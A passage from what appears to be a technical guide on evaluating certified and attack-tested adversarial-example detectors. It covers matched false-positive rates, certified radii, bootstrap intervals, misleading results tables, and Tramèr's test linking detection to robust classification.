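| FPR 1% | TPR | 75% | 53% |
| FPR 1% | Certified TPR at r = 0.1 | 61% | 45% |
| FPR 1% | Certified TPR at r = 0.25 | 37% | 33% |
| FPR 1% | Certified TPR at r = 0.5 | 9% | 18% |
| FPR 1% | Median radius on positives (ceiling) | 0.168 (0.41) | 0.037 (0.67) |
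| FPR 1% | F1 at 0.1% prevalence | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| All thresholds | AUC | 0.983 | 0.955 |
| All thresholds | Guaranteed AUC at r = 0.5, positives altered | 0.760 | 0.839 |

When both detectors are set to an FPR of 1%, detector A has the larger median radius, 0.168 against 0.037 for detector B. Under majority voting, B's median is 60% larger, but B also raises 72% more false alarms. To reach an FPR of 1%, B's threshold has to rise from z = 0 to 1.126, which shortens the radius of every flagged input by 1.126 × 0.5 = 0.563. A's threshold has to rise only to 0.826, which shortens the radius by 0.826 × 0.25 = 0.207.

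The second ranking is fairer, but it is still incomplete, because the median gives only the point where a certified TPR curve crosses 50%. At an FPR of 1% the two curves are

A: Φ(0.674 − 4r) and B: Φ(0.074 − 2r).

The two curves meet at r = 0.3, where both detectors have a certified TPR of 30%. Detector A is better against smaller changes and detector B against larger ones. In this example the crossing point is the same at every FPR, because a stricter FPR subtracts the same amount inside both brackets. With real detectors, it will usually move as the FPR changes.

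The choice therefore depends on the size of attack the operator needs to defend against. Detector A is the better choice if the threat model stops at 0.25. At 0.5, detector B has twice the certified TPR, but it misses far more unaltered attacks. When some attacks are altered by up to 0.5 and the rest are unaltered, detector B is guaranteed to catch more attacks overall only if the altered ones make up more than 72% of the total.

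Certified TPR also depends on the number of copies. With 1,000 copies, the largest radius detector A can certify at this threshold is 0.41, so its certified TPR at radius 0.5 would be zero, while detector B's would be about 9%. Detector A needs about 2,900 copies to certify any positive at radius 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the certified TPRs at that radius are about 8% for A and 17% for B, close to the exact values.

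### Intervals for the difference

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new test sets from the original one. In each round, the evaluator draws as many inputs as the test set contains, with replacement, and recalculates the difference between the detectors. After several thousand rounds, the range of the middle 95% of the differences gives a 95% confidence interval. The bootstrap is paired if the evaluator uses both detectors' results on each drawn input.

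Suppose that both detectors certify 148 of 500 attacks at r = 0.25, detector A alone certifies 38, detector B alone certifies 20, and neither certifies the other 294. The certified TPRs are 37.2% and 33.6%, a difference of 3.6 percentage points, with a paired interval from about 0.6 to 6.6. If the evaluator had treated the results as two separate samples, the interval would have run from −2.3 to 9.5, which includes zero, so detector A's lead could have been due to chance.

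This interval treats the two thresholds as fixed. To include the uncertainty in setting them, the evaluator also redraws the calibration negatives in each round and resets both thresholds. With 10,000 negatives, this adds a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points to each certified TPR, which widens the interval enough to include zero unless the two thresholds tend to move together. If the inputs come in related groups, such as malware families, the evaluator should draw whole groups.

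### Misleading patterns in results tables

Published comparisons often skip some of these steps. The table lists signs that a reader can look for.

| Pattern | How it shows | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| High AUC with no low-FPR figure | AUCs above 0.95, but no TPR at a stated FPR | TPR at the FPR the operator can afford |
| Different FPRs | TPRs near 100% beside FPRs that vary between rows | TPRs at one common FPR |
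| Median equal to the ceiling | Medians that double when σ doubles, or match across detectors | Whether the ceiling formula gives the same number |
| Radius without error rates | Radii or certified shares with no TPR and FPR | Whether a detector that flags everything would score as well |
| Different σ or N | Settings that vary between rows, or are missing | The ceiling for each row |
| Attack on one class only | One "under attack" column, sometimes with an AUC above the clean one | FPR on altered negatives, if the threat model includes them |
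| Abstentions dropped | Radii "over certified inputs", or counts smaller than the test set | The same figures with every input in the denominator |

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* provides an example of different FPRs. Its detectors guard an image classifier by refusing pictures that someone seems to have altered, so the positives are altered pictures that change the classifier's answer. The paper compares one of its detectors with ContraNet, an earlier detector, on CIFAR-10:

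| l2 limit on the attack | New detector: TPR | New detector: FPR | ContraNet: TPR | ContraNet: FPR | ContraNet's TPR at the new detector's FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 15.6% | 87.0% | 9.0% | at least 87.9% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 29.9% | 87.8% | 9.0% | at least 90.6% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 93.6% | 85.0% | 9.0% | at least 98.9% |

A reader can make the correction in the last column without new experiments. If ContraNet also refused a random share of the pictures it now accepts, its FPR could rise to the new detector's level, and its TPR would rise too. A lower threshold would normally do at least as well as random refusals. With this correction, the new detector's lead at a limit of 0.5 shrinks from 15 percentage points to about 1, but at a limit of 0.05 most of the lead remains.

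### Comparing a certified detector with one tested only by attacks

Certified TPR is a lower bound on the worst-case TPR, and the TPR measured under attack is an upper bound. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) likewise treats certified accuracy as a lower bound and accuracy under attack as an upper bound. Its networks' accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, was always higher than their certified accuracy, as valid certificates require.

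Suppose a certified detector has a certified TPR of 37% at some radius, and an uncertified one catches 60% of attacks in a test at the same radius and FPR. These figures don't show which detector has the higher worst-case TPR, because the certified detector's is at least 37% and the uncertified detector's could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. If the uncertified detector had caught only 30%, the certified one would have the higher worst-case TPR on those inputs, apart from the small error allowance. An attack test can't show the reverse, because it gives no lower bound above zero for the uncertified detector.

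The evaluator should therefore attack both detectors, adapting the attacks to each, and also report the certified detector's certified TPR. If the uncertified detector does much better under strong attacks, an operator might reasonably prefer it, but would be relying on nobody finding a better attack.

Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy bound the same quantity only if they are measured on the same inputs with the same limit on changes. In the intrusion-detection study, LLaMA3 on HIKARI withstood 98.4% of attacks, while its certified accuracy was 81.7%. The first figure covers only connections that the detector classified correctly before the attack, while the second covers all connections. The smoothed detector classified 88% of unaltered connections correctly, so it was correct and withstood attack on roughly 87% of all connections. This reduces the gap from 17 percentage points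 to about 5. The limits on changes also differ, since 0.05 is an l-infinity limit for the attacks and an l2 radius for the certificates. Li points out both mismatches and treats the comparison only as a consistency check.

*Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker et al., 2024) tested detectors with attacks only. The attacks changed each pixel value by up to 8/255 and required no access to the target detector's internals. The strongest attack reduced the average AUC of four detectors from 0.875 to about 0. The AUC of HIVE, a commercial tool, fell from 0.989 to 0.766. An attacker with access to HIVE's internals might reduce its AUC much further, so 0.766 is only an upper bound on its worst-case AUC.

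To compare detectors with different clean performance, Mavali and colleagues also divide the fall in AUC by the clean AUC, which gives 23% for HIVE. This ratio needs to be read alongside the clean AUC, because a detector that gave random scores would have a ratio of zero, the best possible result.

### Partly certified detectors

Some detectors have a proof for only part of their results. The detectors in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* use the classifier's margin, which is the gap between its highest class score and the next highest. If L limits how fast the class scores can change, and an attacker changes the classifier's answer with an l2 change of at most ε, then

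margin after the attack ≤ √2 × L × ε − margin before the attack.

The margin before the attack is never negative, so a detector that refuses every input with a margin of at most √2 × L × ε catches every successful attack of size ε.

For most networks, nobody knows a useful value of L. The practical detectors estimate it near each input, and the proof applies only if the estimate is high enough. Checking this requires the original picture, which the operator doesn't have. The paper therefore reports the share of test attacks that both met this condition and were refused by the detector.

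This share is not a certified TPR, because it depends on the attacks in the test. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.1, one detector's share was 75.0% against a standard attack but 8.5% against an attack designed to target that detector. The detector still refused all the attacks in both tests. A more cautious estimate of L raised the 8.5% to 77.5%.

Mixing the two kinds of figure can make a fully certified detector look better than it is. On a network with a known L, the paper's discussion reports an FPR of 35% to 41% for its "fully certified" detector at a limit of 0.5, against 86% and 96% for two earlier certified methods. According to the paper's results table, the 35% to 41% rates belong to the detectors that estimate L, which had a proof for only 50% to 65% of the attacks. The fully certified detector's FPR was 58.5%, which is still lower than the earlier methods' rates but by a smaller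 margin.

### Tramèr's test of plausibility

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) links detection to classification, which gives readers a way to judge whether a detector's results are believable when it has only been tested with attacks. The paper considers a classifier that can reject an input instead of labelling it. The classifier is robust on an input x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. A smoothed detector is a classifier of this kind if its operator sends abstentions for review.

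Given such a system, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2. For an altered input x̂, it works as follows:

1. If the original system gives x̂ a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it doesn't reject, and return that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

Suppose the system is robust on x up to ε, and x̂ lies within ε/2 of x. The search for an accepted input within ε/2 of x̂ can't fail, because the system accepts x. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the system accepts it, so its label must be correct. The new classifier therefore has at least the same robust accuracy as the original system, at half the distance. Error-correcting codes have a similar property, since a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

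Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can become a detector for attacks up to ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2. If an attacker moves x by at most ε to x̂, their midpoint is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels it correctly. The detector therefore either gives x̂ the same correct label or rejects it. The detector is less accurate than the classifier on unaltered inputs, because it also rejects those on which the classifier isn't robust.

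To apply the test, a reader converts a detector's published rates into a robust accuracy with detection, which is at least

1 − FPR − FNR − error rate on unaltered inputs,

where the FNR is 1 − TPR. One CIFAR-10 detector had an FPR of 20%, an FNR of 19% and an error rate of 5% against l2 attacks of up to 4.0. Its robust accuracy with detection was therefore at least 56%. If that were true against every attack, it would imply a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at 2.0, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

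Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier better than the best one known. The table gives some of the results:

| Data | Attack limit ε | Accuracy implied at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.2 (l2) | at least 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (l2) | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (l2) | at least 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (l-infinity) | at least 66% | 79% |
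| ImageNet | 10/255 (l-infinity) | at least 76% | 30% |

The fourth row shows one of the two detectors that passed. For each of the others, either the detector contains an unnoticed breakthrough in classification or the attacks used to test it were too weak. Tramèr thinks weak attacks are the more likely explanation, because most of the studies used fixed attacks that weren't adapted to the detector. Researchers later broke several of these detectors with stronger attacks.

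The same test is useful for newer results. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) adds a detector to three classifiers and reports that robust accuracy rose from 55.9% to 83.1% for the most robust one and from 6.8% to 77.4% for the least robust. If these figures count rejected clean inputs as errors, the second result implies that the least robust network, which full-size attacks almost always fool, can be turned into a classifier with 77% robust accuracy against attacks half that size. This isn't a contradiction, because half-size attacks are weaker, but if 77% is far above the best current classifier's robust accuracy at that distance, the detector should be tested against stronger attacks.

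### Limits of the test

Passing the test doesn't show that a detector is useful. The margin-based detector with an FPR of 93.6% passes easily, because rejecting that many clean inputs limits its robust accuracy with detection to 6.4%. The test can't be applied to a study that reports only AUC, because AUC doesn't give the FPR and FNR at any one threshold.

The proof also needs a distance in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The size of the altered patch, the usual measure for a sticker placed on a picture, doesn't have this property. The reverse construction also needs a point halfway between two inputs, which exists for l2 and l-infinity distances but not for every distance.

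An implausible result means less for certified detectors, because anyone with unlimited computing power could certify an ordinary robust classifier by checking every nearby input. A slow classifier with record certified accuracy therefore wouldn't be surprising. Even so, Tramèr found that the best certified results of the time closely matched the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39% accuracy at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. When both distances were doubled, the classifier reached 33% at 8/255 and the detector 32% at 16/255.

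Tramèr's definition lets a system reject altered inputs without penalty, even when the change is tiny. An attacker could exploit this to get legitimate users' inputs rejected or to flood the reviewers. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) adds a penalty for such rejections that depends on the size of the change. The doubling of the distance also doesn't apply in every setting. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) studies classifiers that adapt to the test inputs before labelling them. These classifiers are robust at particular points, but Tramèr's argument requires robustness at every nearby input.

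The most important limit is computing power, because searching every input within ε/2 is intractable for a neural network. A good detector therefore doesn't give anyone a practical classifier. Tramèr is suspicious of strong detectors because he thinks extra computation wouldn't make classifiers much more robust. The evidence is that robust classifiers seem to be limited by training data rather than computing power, and the construction uses no more data than the original detector.

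Later work supports this view for classification but not for every task. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) proves that, under its definitions, detecting harmful inputs and answering them correctly are equivalent for classification. For tasks with many correct answers, such as generating text, it constructs an example in which a defender can answer correctly but can't detect the attack.

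*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), a later version of the paper, proves that computation after an input arrives can make a defence stronger than any fixed model. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and an artificial generative task, so it doesn't vindicate the image detectors that failed Tramèr's test. Gluch and colleagues also cite a 2022 evaluation in which none of the tested defences that adapt to each input improved on fixed ones. But they cite other experiments in which more reasoning time often made language models more robust, so an implausible result for a language model is weaker evidence of a faulty test.
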